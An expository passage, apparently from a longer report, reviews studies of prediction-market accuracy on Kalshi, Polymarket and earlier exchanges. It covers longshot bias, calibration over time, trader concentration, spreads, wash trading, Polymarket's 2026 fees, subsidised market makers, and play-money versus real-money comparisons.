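Buyers of the cheapest contracts lost over 60% of their money, but the error in cents was small. A 5-cent contract that pays out 3% of the time loses its buyers 40% on average, although its price is only two cents too high. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a line to profits and prices, which implies that 10-cent contracts were about 1.4 cents too expensive on average and 90-cent contracts 1.4 cents too cheap. Reporting a 10% chance when the true figure was 8.6% would not mislead readers much. Very low prices are less reliable. If a 2-cent contract loses its buyers 60% on average, its true chance of paying out is 0.8%, so the price implies a chance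 two and a half times as high as the true one.

Takers lost 31.46% on the average contract and makers lost 9.64%. Makers get better prices by definition, and at that time Kalshi charged them no fee. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%. But makers also lost money on contracts costing 10 cents or less, so impatience and fees can't fully explain the losses.

Bürgi and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to traders' beliefs. Their model fits the data if traders slightly overestimate small chances, so that the average belief about a 5% event is about 9%. With unbiased beliefs, the model predicts that makers profit most on the cheapest contracts, the reverse of what happened. However, the model assumes that everyone buys one contract of a standard size. That assumption describes most traders fairly well, since the median trade on Kalshi was $35, but the model doesn't show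 what would happen if well-informed people bet much more.

Kalshi's cap can't have caused most of the bias. Total stakes on the median contract were about a third of the $25,000 limit for a single trader, and the total typically exceeded that limit only in about the busiest fifth of contracts. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that competition didn't eliminate the bias because the markets were too small for professional investors, the pattern was not widely known, and the bets were risky. The makers' returns averaged 2.6%, with a standard deviation of 33%.

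The bias was weaker in 2025. By the same calculation, a 10-cent contract was about 1.9 cents too expensive in 2024 and 0.8 cents too expensive in the first four months of 2025. Kalshi had replaced its hard limits on many contracts with review levels in November 2024, so the timing is consistent with caps having contributed to the bias. But Kalshi also began listing sports contracts in early 2025, and trading rose substantially, so the data don't show whether replacing the limits reduced the bias.

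### Three averages from the same Polymarket trades

On Kalshi, the average contract lost 20% before fees, even though traders as a group broke even before fees. This is possible because the average gives cheap and expensive contracts equal weight. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined how much such averaging choices matter. They used 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 and calculated what each purchase would have earned if held until settlement.

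Polymarket groups related contracts into events, such as the 2024 presidential election, which had separate contracts on Trump, Harris and others. The researchers could therefore weight every dollar, every contract or every event equally.

| Equal weight for each | Return below 10 cents | 95% interval | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.8% |
| Contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.3% |
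| Event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.4% |

Longshots did worse in events with many contracts. An event with 40 contracts counts 40 times in the second row but only once in the third, so the loss in the second row becomes a gain in the third. Longshots also did worse in the events where people spent most on them, which explains the large loss per dollar, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat the event average as secondary because some events contain competing answers to one question, while others contain outcomes that can all happen.

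The bias matters less to people who quote prices as probabilities than to people who bet. Under all three weightings, contracts below 10 cents paid out at rates within a quarter of a percentage point of those their prices implied. The percentage losses are larger because each is a small error divided by a very small price. The bias also appears at less extreme prices. With contracts weighted equally, the largest losses came at around 20 to 25 cents and the largest gains at around 60.

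The results also vary by subject.

| Category | Longshot return, contracts equal | Longshot return, dollars equal |
|---|---|---|
| Tech | −20.7% | −18.9% |
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% |
| Culture | −26.5% | −18.8% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% |

Tech is the category closest to AI. Its longshots lost money both per contract and per dollar, while its favourites gained about 0.8%. The loss per contract is statistically clear, with an interval from 5.6% to 35.7%, but the loss per dollar is not. The category is also small, with 4,308 contracts in 1,016 events and 1.1% of the money. Cheap tech contracts on Polymarket are therefore probably overpriced, but it is unclear by how much.

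### Fees and collateral don't account for it

Many Polymarket contracts had no trading fee during this period. Longshots on these contracts still lost 5.2% with contracts weighted equally and 20.8% per dollar, though the second figure is again imprecise. Longshots on contracts with fees lost more by the first measure and less by the second.

Locked-up money is another possible cause of pricing errors. In a race with three candidates, creating a Yes and a No contract on each one takes $3. On some events, Polymarket lets traders share collateral, so $1 is enough to create a Yes contract on every candidate, because exactly one of those contracts will pay. This should make it cheaper to sell overpriced longshots. On PredictIt, prices that added up to more than $1 fell sharply when a similar rule took effect.

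Longshot losses on Polymarket were no smaller where traders could share collateral. When contracts counted equally, the losses were 7.8% with sharing and 5.9% without it. Per dollar, they were 25.8% and 9.8%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compared different events rather than the same events before and after a change, so the result doesn't show that sharing collateral causes larger losses. It also doesn't contradict the PredictIt result, which concerned whether prices added up to $1 rather than whether each price was right.

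A small group of gamblers doesn't explain the losses on longshots either. The 10% of accounts with the strongest habit of buying longshots made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases and lost 22% on them, while everyone else lost 20% on theirs.

Prices seem to correct late. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tracked a set of longshot contracts whose buyers had posted an offer and waited for a seller. These contracts traded about 7% higher a day after the purchase but had lost 36% by settlement. A trader who sold after a day might have made money on an overpriced contract, which gives traders a reason to buy one.

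So longshots can be overpriced even when there is no cap or fee and traders can share collateral. A cap, a fee or being unable to share collateral could still make the error larger.

### How the calibration slope changes with time

The calibration slope is the number b in the formula

logit(outcome probability) = a + b × logit(price),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds. The number a captures a general lean towards Yes or No. If it is zero, the formula raises the odds implied by the price to the power b. A price of 70 cents means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. With a slope of 1.83, the odds become 2.33 to the power 1.83, which is 4.7, or a probability of 83%.

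In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Nam Anh Le fitted this formula to 58.7 million Kalshi trades through the end of 2025, grouped by subject, time to settlement and trade size. Averaged across subjects and trade sizes, the slope was 0.99 in the last hour before settlement and 1.32 more than a month before it. Prices were therefore about right in the last hour but too close to 50 cents more than a month out.

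| Category | Last hour | 2 days to a week | More than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

The next table shows what some of these slopes would mean for a reader, if a is zero.

| Price | Slope 0.69 (weather, last hour) | Slope 1.32 (average, over a month) | Slope 1.83 (politics, 2 days to a week) |
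|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 18% | 5% | 2% |
| 20 cents | 28% | 14% | 7% |
| 70 cents | 64% | 75% | 83% |
| 90 cents | 82% | 95% | 98% |

Page and Clemen reported a similar pattern on Intrade in 2013. Longshots were too expensive and favourites too cheap when settlement was far off, but prices had no significant error close to settlement. On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found the bias even in the last prices before closing. Their result may differ from Le's slope of 0.99 because they included prices below 5 cents and above 95, which Le left out.

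Locked-up money can explain only part of the effect of time. Suppose a contract has a year to run and pays no interest, and traders could earn 4% elsewhere. The no-trade band for an event with a 5% chance then extends up to 8.7 cents, but a slope of 1.32 implies a price of about 10 cents. Many contracts in Le's longest group probably had far less than a year to run, and Kalshi has paid interest on positions since October 2024, both of which would narrow the band. Traders may also disagree more about distant events, which in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model keeps prices too close to 50 cents.

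None of Le's six categories is technology, and Le's comparison with Polymarket excluded the leftover group that contained contracts on technology launches. Someone who wanted to correct the price of an AI contract more than a month before settlement would therefore have to use the slope for another subject. For a contract priced at 20 cents, the entertainment slope gives a probability of 21% and the sports slope gives 8%.

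### Large trades and compressed political prices

Politics is the outlier in Le's data and also on Polymarket, where the average slope was 1.45 for politics and 1.06 for both sports and crypto. Polymarket has no fixed cap, so something else must keep its political prices too close to 50 cents. Strong disagreement is a plausible cause, since in theory it can have this effect without a cap.

Bürgi and colleagues found only a weak and statistically unclear bias in Kalshi's political contracts. Different weighting probably explains part of the conflict with Le's results. Bürgi and colleagues gave every listed contract equal weight, whereas Le's main figures weight each trade by the number of contracts traded. When Le counted each trade once, the slope for political contracts fell by 0.33 on average.

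Prices were more compressed in larger political trades on Kalshi. The slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. This is weak evidence for caps, because a trade of more than 100 contracts can still be small. At 40 cents each, 101 contracts cost about $40, far below PredictIt's limit. Trades of more than 100 contracts also made up 94% of Kalshi's political volume, so the comparison is between almost the whole market and a few very small bets.

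The gap is also uncertain. Le estimates it at 0.53, but resampling whole events gives a range from 0.12 to 1.80, and Polymarket's data show no reliable gap. Le mentions position limits as one possible response but doesn't recommend them, because large trades may also carry information.

### The few accounts that move prices

Caps do the most damage if a few people hold most of the information. Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* describes a study of 1.7 million accounts with $13.7 billion in trading between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of the accounts made persistent profits, and their trades caused most of the movement in prices towards the right answer. These traders reacted to news first, and their trades predicted both later prices and final outcomes. The majority of accounts supplied most of the trading volume, and their losses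 funded the skilled traders' profits.

High profits alone don't identify skilled traders. According to The Jerusalem Post's report on the same study, only 12% of the top earners did better than luck alone would produce in simulations, and 44% of the accounts that qualified as skilled stayed skilled.

Three per cent of 1.7 million accounts is about 50,000, so a presidential market could attract enough skilled traders to correct a price even under a tight cap. But the study covers almost 99,000 events, and a small contract may attract one skilled trader or none.

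Other researchers doubt that the winners know more than everyone else. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) found that the top 1% of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5% of all profits. *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), by three of the same researchers in Investments & Wealth Review, reports that about 40% of users made a profit and that the top 0.1% of traders made roughly half of all gains. Successful traders mostly posted offers and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted whatever price was available. Traders' performance in one month only modestly predicted their performance in the next, and Akey and colleagues warn that even this may reflect which accounts stayed in the sample. They think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits.

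In a paper summarized in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, Joshua Della Vedova found that retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and still lost money, while automated traders did so about half the time and earned $133 million. On his account, traders profit by buying at good prices, and no type of trader forecasts better than the price itself.

The two sides partly measure different things. Gomez-Cram and co-authors tested whether an account's trades predict where the price will go, but a trader can profit steadily from the spread without being able to predict that. The difference matters when designing a cap. If the largest accounts mainly post offers, capping them would leave fewer offers and wider spreads, and exempting market makers, as Kalshi's rulebook does, would prevent most of the harm from the cap. If they mainly supply information, much of the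 harm would remain despite the exemption.

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) notes that neither line of work separates skill at judging whether an event will happen from skill at judging when. For a contract on whether a company will release a model by the end of a given month, the main uncertainty may be the release date.

Volume in Kalshi's 2024 election markets was even more concentrated when traders are grouped by how often they traded. Crane and Strumpf found that people with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of volume. In the main presidential contracts, these traders put 64% of their money on Trump and earned the highest returns of any group. People who traded only once put 73% on Harris and earned the lowest. One election isn't enough to establish that the most active traders were more skilful, but the volume figures show how much a few traders can outweigh everyone else when limits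 are loose.

### Two traders with millions

In the last two weeks of the 2012 US presidential campaign, one trader on Intrade placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $4 million. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi studied the exchange's trading records and could not establish the trader's motive, but the bets were consistent with the suspected manipulation. Crane and Strumpf summarize that work as showing that Intrade's prices leaned towards the views of the best-funded traders rather than the best-informed.

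In October 2024, a French trader used several Polymarket accounts to bet more than $30 million on Trump. Sethi suggested that manipulation probably explained Polymarket's high Trump price, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, when the trader's identity and motive were known. The trader, who had paid for a private poll that asked people how their neighbours would vote, told The Wall Street Journal that the only aim was to make money.

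The two traders would have been hard to tell apart while they were betting. A cap of $850 would have stopped both from betting so much. It would also have made the private poll a waste of money, which is the drawback of caps that Siemroth's theory predicts. But Trump's victory doesn't prove that the second trader improved the price.

The 2024 bets seem to have moved the price less than the headlines suggested. In the last month of the campaign, Trump's average price was 2.5 cents higher on Polymarket than on Kalshi, a small gap for bets that large. The gap may understate the effect, because traders could buy on one exchange and sell on the other, which would have moved Kalshi's price too.

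Polymarket's contracts on the presidency attracted about $3.6 billion of trading, which helps explain why they absorbed such a bet. The median Kalshi contract has less than $9,000 staked over its whole life, so a trader with a few thousand dollars could have far more influence on the price, and a $25,000 limit would not prevent this.

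## Trading volume, spreads and new fees: do thinner markets forecast worse?

Polymarket's contracts on the 2024 presidency could absorb bets of $30 million, but many contracts on unlikely events can't absorb a few hundred dollars. In *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets*, Li, Chaliasos and Xu (2026) examined the order books of 673 Polymarket contracts as they stood on 24 September 2026. Each contract had one side priced between 0.5 and 5 cents and at least two weeks to run. For each, they compared the cost of buying 10,000 contracts on the unlikely side with the mid-price, which is halfway between the best buying and selling prices.

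In the 159 markets where at least $100,000 of offers were waiting, the purchase cost 1.12 times the mid-price. In the other 514, the median was 6.6 times, and 27 of those markets didn't have enough offers to complete the purchase at any price. If the mid-price is 2 cents, the figures come to:

| 10,000 contracts | Cost |
|---|---|
| At the mid-price | $200 |
| In a deep market | $224 |
| In a typical thin market | $1,320 |

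The books change through the day, but in nine further snapshots the median for the thin markets stayed above 4.5 times the mid-price.

Few people sell such contracts because selling ties up so much money. Someone who sells 10,000 contracts at 2 cents must lock up $9,800 to earn at most $200. Li and colleagues propose a new trading mechanism to deal with this, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but their figures come from public order books.

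A well-informed trader can correct the price in a thin market with little money, but the profit may not cover the cost of the research, and a badly informed trader can move the price just as cheaply. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether thin markets forecast worse.

### Mid-prices, last prices and displayed probabilities

The mid-price is a fair summary when the best offers to buy and sell are close together, but on Polymarket they often aren't. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) calculated daily spreads for more than 1.5 million markets between February and August 2026. Where there was a usable order book, the median spread was 3.8 cents, and a quarter of the daily spreads were 26 cents or more. These figures give an obscure contract the same weight as a popular one.

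Suppose the best offer to buy Yes is 2 cents and the best offer to sell it is 28 cents. The mid-price is 15 cents, but neither a trader who puts the chance at 5% nor one who puts it at 25% would accept either offer. The offers are therefore no better evidence for 15% than for 5% or 25%. The mid-price can also change without a trade. If someone raises the buy offer to 12 cents, the mid-price rises to 20 cents.

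Mid-prices are stranger when an order book has offers on only one side. Polymarket's data feed fills in a missing selling price as $1, so a lone offer to buy at 20 cents gives a mid-price of 60 cents. When there are no offers on either side, the feed shows a placeholder of 50 cents, which a careless user could mistake for a 50% forecast.

The last price at least comes from a real trade, but in a thin market that trade may be weeks old. In the example, it could be 2 cents if the seller was impatient or 28 if the buyer was. The percentage on Kalshi's website is the last price, so a reader who sees only that can't tell how wide the spread was.

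A market can have a narrow spread but few contracts available at the best prices. Dubach (2026) studied 600 Polymarket markets in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* and found that the best prices typically accounted for only about 14% of the contracts on offer at the ten best price levels. Spreads were also wider relative to price on unlikely events, with a median of 18% of the mid-price for contracts below 10 cents, compared with 4% for those near 50 cents.

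### What trading volume counts

Most studies of thin markets use trading volume because it is easier to obtain than old order books. Volume is a poor substitute on Polymarket, partly because simple totals count some money more than once. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) covers 1.2 billion trade records from the exchange's first version, which ran from November 2022 to April 2026. Those records total $60.9 billion, but only $28.6 billion without the ones that list Polymarket's own routing accounts as traders.

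Some of the rest may be wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with accomplices to make a market look busier than it is. Dubach cites an estimate by Sirolly and colleagues that a quarter of Polymarket's lifetime volume looks like wash trading. Dubach's own figures are much lower, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 22% across the 600 markets. These are lower bounds, because they include only accounts that traded with themselves and pairs that reversed a trade within about four minutes, and so miss more elaborate rings.

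### Hard questions look like bad prices

Suppose an event's true chance is q and its contract trades at price p. The expected Brier score is

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)².

A contract's expected Brier score is the sum of the event's uncertainty and the squared error in the price. A contract priced correctly at 50 cents has an expected score of 0.25. A contract priced at 15 cents when the true chance is 5% has an expected score of 0.058, even though its price is three times too high. Ranking markets by Brier score, where lower is better, would therefore put the mispriced contract ahead of the correctly priced one.

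Popular and unpopular contracts tend to cover different kinds of question, which complicates any comparison between them. In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous (2026) studied 802,863 settled Polymarket markets and found that information available when a contract was listed, above all its topic, explained about 75% of the variation in its eventual trading volume (on a logarithmic scale). The relationship was unstable, and a model trained on earlier periods predicted volume in later ones badly. But within a given period, sorting markets by volume largely means sorting them by subject.

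In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much the result can depend on a few hard questions. They started with Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets by volume and kept the 679 for which they had both a Yes-or-No outcome and a price from a week before settlement. They called a market high-attention if it ranked in the top quarter by volume, number of trades and number of traders, and checked whether the price was within 25 cents of the outcome.

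| | High attention | Lower attention |
|---|---|---|
| Markets within 25 cents of the outcome | 89% | 71% |
| Share of money in markets that missed by more | 35% | 27% |

The busiest contracts did better when counted by market but worse when counted by dollar. Only 19 busy markets missed by more than 25 cents, and 79% of the money in them was on the 2024 presidential election. Trump's contract cost 66.7 cents a week before the vote, so it was bound to miss by at least 33 cents whoever won, and that miss isn't evidence of a bad price. The 89% isn't evidence of good prices either, because a contract on something everyone knows won't happen passes the 25-cent test easily.

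Lifetime volume causes another problem because it includes trading that took place after the forecast. If people rush to trade a longshot in the days when it comes true, the contract ends up in the high-volume group with a large error in its forecast from the week before. A simple comparison would then link high volume with bad forecasts, even though the surprise caused the volume. Li and colleagues avoided selecting contracts by lifetime volume because doing so favours eventual winners.

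### Three studies with different answers

The earliest of these studies, *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008), examined sport and financial contracts on the TradeSports exchange, all close to settlement. Prices of more liquid contracts were no closer to the eventual outcomes than those of less liquid ones, and were sometimes further away.

Tetlock's explanation is that people who post offers and wait may not realize that better-informed traders will accept them. In the inflation contract described at the beginning, $3,336 worth of Yes was on sale at 33 cents. If news had raised the true chance to 45% and the sellers had left their offers in place, informed traders would have had to buy all of it before the price could rise. With an $850 cap, four traders would have been needed to do that. A deep order book can therefore delay a price's response to news, and a cap makes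 the delay longer. Consistent with this explanation, Tetlock found that people whose offers were accepted while a lot of information was arriving lost money on average.

Makers may be less naive today. On Kalshi they lost much less than takers, and automated traders can withdraw an offer moments after news breaks. Tetlock's result is a good reason not to assume that deeper markets always forecast better, but it may not apply to modern exchanges.

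Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, found that long-running markets benefited from higher trading volume. In an essay for Asterisk (2026), Schwarz analysed markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026, excluding subjects such as sport and cryptocurrency prices, which Schwarz considered uninformative. Schwarz used AI tools to pick out 6,797 potentially useful markets and compared their prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes.

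Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, those with higher volume were more accurate. This was true on both exchanges, and also for the markets Schwarz had judged less useful. Shorter markets showed no statistically significant relationship between volume and accuracy. Schwarz suggests that heavy trading in short markets may come from less informed people betting on entertaining topics, or from a few people making large bets.

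Many contracts on AI milestones run for longer than 90 days, so the result is relevant to them. But Schwarz did not vary the volume of any market, and among long-running markets, the heavily traded ones may still cover easier questions than the quiet ones. The trend in accuracy over time is only loosely consistent with a benefit from volume, because the useful markets became more accurate until early 2025, although their volume had stopped growing in late 2024.

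Qin and Yang measured thinness by the spread instead and found a result in the opposite direction. Across 1,019 settled Polymarket markets, those with wider spreads had lower Brier scores, meaning more accurate forecasts. A spread 1 cent wider was associated with a score about 0.04 lower, a large difference given that answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

They suggest that wide spreads deter casual bettors from niche markets and leave the pricing to informed specialists, while popular markets with narrow spreads attract people who bet on sentiment. This is plausible, but they did not identify the specialists or test whether those traders were better informed, and they don't conclude that trading costs improve forecasts. Their calculation adjusts for a market's category and average price, but it assumes a straight-line effect of price, while uncertainty is greatest at 50 cents and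 falls as the price approaches zero or a dollar. Part of the result could therefore be due to easier questions in the markets with wide spreads.

The sample also has little to do with AI. Another measure in the calculation was available only for politics, cryptocurrency and short-term price movements, and not for the science and technology category in which Qin and Yang put AI contracts.

### House races against an outside forecast

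A fairer test compares a market with another forecast of the same event, so that the uncertainty is the same for both. Crane and Strumpf compared Kalshi's prices with FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecasts for the 2024 US elections.

| Contests | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi's Brier score | FiveThirtyEight's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential race, by state | $47.5 million | 0.041 | 0.053 |
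| 19 Senate races | $10.1 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

Kalshi's forecasts were better in markets that attracted more money. In the House districts, its prices were hardly better than forecasting 50% every time, and they beat FiveThirtyEight's forecast in only four of the 24. Someone who bet on Kalshi according to FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have made 58 cents per dollar staked, before fees. The districts attracted about $9,800 each, roughly as much as the median Kalshi contract attracts over its life, so they may be more typical of the exchange than the presidential race.

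This is the most direct evidence that thin markets forecast worse, but it is limited. Kalshi opened the district contracts only six days before the election, so traders had little time to correct the prices. All 24 districts voted on the same day, so their results partly reflected the same national swing. Crane and Strumpf say the sample is too small to tell whether thin trading or a bad week made the forecasts worse.

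### The fees Polymarket introduced in 2026

None of these studies changed trading conditions in some markets but not others. Polymarket came close when it introduced fees in stages. According to Qin and Yang, fees began in January 2026 for cryptocurrency, February for some sports leagues, and March for politics, entertainment and most other subjects. They compared the change in trading in markets that had begun to charge fees with the change over the same months in markets that hadn't.

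Under the current rules of Polymarket, the fee formula has the same form as Kalshi's. According to *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026), the rate for politics is 0.04, so the fee on a 50-cent contract is

0.04 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 1 cent.

The fee on a 50-cent contract is 1 cent, which is 1% of the $1 payout but 2% of the stake. On a 1-cent contract the fee is 0.04 cents. Polymarket pays part of the fees to market makers to encourage narrower spreads. For most subjects that share is 25%, according to pineanalytics in *Polymarket Fee Rollout*.

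Spreads nevertheless widened in Qin and Yang's main sample. The effective spread, their estimate of the gap between what a taker pays and the underlying price, rose by about 0.8 cents. They suggest that the fee drove away casual traders, leaving makers to trade with a better-informed group, and that makers demanded a wider spread to protect themselves. Trading became more one-sided, which fits this explanation, but it was already changing before the fees began.

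Wash trading fell because the new fees made trading with oneself cost money, but the drop was only 0.036 percentage points of volume. To identify wash trading, Qin and Yang looked for money that moved in a loop among up to five accounts. They haven't checked this method against confirmed cases.

Qin and Yang urge caution about the size of these effects. The effective spread and wash trading both had stable trends before the fees, which supports attributing their later changes to the fees. But the margins of error are implausibly small, with the estimated rise in spreads more than 170 times its standard error, and Qin and Yang think the method understates the uncertainty. The method can also give wrong estimates if fees affect some subjects more than others, and they have left testing for this to later work.

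The estimated increase of 0.8 cents also looks large beside the paper's own annual figures. The median effective spread rose only 0.11 cents, from 0.67 cents in 2025 to 0.78 cents in the first four months of 2026. An average effect can be bigger than a change in the median, and some markets had no fees for most of that period, but a 0.8-cent increase across all markets should have been more visible.

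The start date used for the fees may also be wrong. Other accounts say fees on most subjects began on 30 March. If so, treating March as a month with fees mislabels nearly all of it, and the records, which end on 28 April, include only four weeks of trading with fees.

Most importantly, the experiment measured trading quality, not forecast accuracy. It would be a mistake to combine the 0.8-cent rise with Qin and Yang's separate result on spreads and conclude that the fees improved Brier scores by 0.033, because that result compares different markets and, by their own interpretation, reflects who trades in them. Fees could improve prices by keeping out people who bet on sentiment, but they could also make prices worse, because informed traders take part to profit from those people's losses.

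No later study appears to have tracked both spreads and forecast errors as fees were introduced. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compared longshot returns with and without fees, but on different contracts. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) proposes measuring spreads, depth and calibration together as professional traders arrive, but tests the method only on synthetic data. Polymarket's move to a new exchange system on 28 April 2026 can't provide the missing evidence, because it cancelled every open order and affected all markets at once, leaving no unaffected markets for comparison.

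### Paying to keep a price available

A sponsor who wants a forecast on an unpopular question can pay for the liquidity. The standard tool is an automated market maker, as on Manifold, but with a formula designed by the economist Robin Hanson. The sponsor chooses a number b, in dollars, that sets how deep the market is. When traders have bought Y Yes contracts and N No contracts, the total in the program's formula is

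C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)),

and each new buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of Yes is e^(Y/b) divided by the sum in the brackets, so it starts at 50 cents and rises as people buy Yes.

The sponsor can't lose more than b × ln 2, or about 69% of b. At the start Y and N are zero and C is b × ln 2, so the traders have paid C − b × ln 2 in total. If the event happens, the program owes them Y dollars. C is always greater than Y, so the payout exceeds the money collected by less than b × ln 2. The same reasoning applies to No. With b at $1,000, the limit is $693:

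| Traders push Yes from 50 cents to | Contracts bought | Traders pay | Sponsor loses if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | 405 | $223 | $182 |
| 80 cents | 1,386 | $916 | $470 |
| 90 cents | 2,197 | $1,609 | $588 |
| 99 cents | 4,595 | $3,912 | $683 |

Li and colleagues describe the loss as a subsidy to better-informed traders. The subsidy gives them a reason to take part even when nobody else wants to bet against them, which a thin order book does not.

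A market on an unlikely event is hard to make both deep and cheap, because it needs a larger subsidy. If the sponsor opens the market at 2 cents instead of 50, the maximum loss is b × ln 50, or 3.9 times b. To keep that loss at $693, the sponsor has to cut b to about $177, and then anyone can push the price from 2 cents to 10 with $15.

A price that is always available may still be wrong. On Manifold, more than half of the errors that Rasooly and Rozzi introduced were still in the price after two months. The subsidy has to be large enough to make finding and correcting such errors worth a trader's time.

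Li and colleagues propose that many markets on rare events share one reserve of money, since such events seldom happen together. They calculate that for 100 unrelated events with a 2% chance each, $1 of reserve supports about $55 of possible payouts, compared with $1.02 if the seller must be able to pay every winner in full. In return, traders accept up to a 1% chance that winners receive less than they are owed. But if the correlation between events is just 0.1, $1 supports only about $6, and contracts on AI milestones that depend on the same technical progress could easily be more correlated than that.

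## Play money and forecasts without betting compared with real money

The case against caps and fees depends on the assumption that people correct prices to make money. If accuracy depended on large stakes, play-money markets should forecast badly, since a correct bet there earns only points. Most direct tests of this have used questions that settled within days or weeks.

### A tie on football games

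*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared prices for 208 American football games on TradeSports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money. The study used the last price on each site before noon on game day. It also entered both sets of prices in an online contest against 1,947 people who estimated each team's chance of winning.

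| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) | Average of contest entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.227 |
| Contest rank after 14 weeks | 12th | 11th | 39th |

Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures and had an interest in the result. But *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports that Wolfers had bet a bottle of wine that real money would win.

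The tie is only weak evidence that the two sites were equally accurate, because their prices differed by just 3.4 percentage points on average. If TradeSports' prices had always matched the true probabilities, and the whole gap was NewsFutures' error, NewsFutures' Brier score would have been only about 0.002 worse on average. It would have taken roughly 1,800 games to distinguish that difference from chance. The experiment therefore can't show which site was better, though traders without money at stake set prices within a few points, on average, of those set by traders with money at stake.

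NewsFutures traders may have got close to the right price by looking up the odds, because newspapers and bookmakers publish a great deal about football.

Slamka, Luckner and colleagues found similar results for soccer in *An Empirical Investigation of the Forecast Accuracy of Play-Money Prediction Markets* (2008), which compared a play-money market on the 2006 World Cup with two German bookmakers. The market's favourite won 38 of the 64 matches, while the bookmakers' favourites won 37 and 43, and neither bookmaker's result differed from the market's by a statistically significant amount. Counting winning favourites is a crude test, like the one that gave PredictIt its 93% score. The bookmakers' experts also set the odds themselves and rarely changed them, so the study compared play money with professional forecasters more than with a real-money market.

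### Where real money did better

Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) compared real-money and play-money markets on team sports and other events. According to the summary in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008), the two were about equally accurate on baseball, basketball and hockey. Real money was significantly more accurate on whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall that day, and on a small set of other events that included tennis, golf and politics. Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that sports traders in both kinds of market can consult bookmakers' odds, whereas people with better information on other subjects trade where they can profit from it.

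Gruca and colleagues compared forecasts of box-office takings for 19 films on the Iowa Electronic Markets, which have a $500 cap, and the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money game. The average error was 41% on the Iowa markets and 31% on the play-money exchange, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). Comparisons of play money with capped real money are rare, but the cap had little to do with this result. In nine of the 19 markets, all the Iowa traders were students whom the organizers had given $5 or $10 to trade with.

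All these studies compare different sites with different users. Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010), in *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, avoided this problem by using iPredict, which ran both kinds of contract. Across all 44,169 trading observations, play money was slightly but not significantly more accurate. When they compared contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate. The play-money questions were easier overall, which had apparently hidden the advantage of real money. This is a reason to distrust any comparison that doesn't match the questions.

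### What play-money traders compete for

Play-money traders compete for reputation and sometimes for small prizes. NewsFutures held a monthly auction in which the richest players could bid points for prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Hypermind, the play-money market Servan-Schreiber runs today, has paid its best traders €72,000 over 12 years, in proportion to their profits.

Points also give more influence to people who have been right before. The main way to get rich in a play-money market is to predict well, whereas a trader in a real-money market may be rich because of a salary or an inheritance. Some NewsFutures traders had built up 20,000 times the initial allowance. In He and Treich's formula, belief and wealth should then vary together in a way that improves the price.

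If this effect were strong, play-money markets would become more accurate with age. Gruca and colleagues found no such trend in the Hollywood Stock Exchange's forecasts for more than 500 films. The average error was 37% in 1999, 30% in 2000, 33% in 2001 and 36% in 2002. Gruca and colleagues suggest that newcomers diluted the influence of experienced traders, as the number of registered users grew from 350,000 in 1999 to more than a million by 2003. A site can also weaken the effect by giving new points to traders who have lost most of theirs, as NewsFutures did. Hypermind does not replace lost points.

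### The 2022 midterm elections

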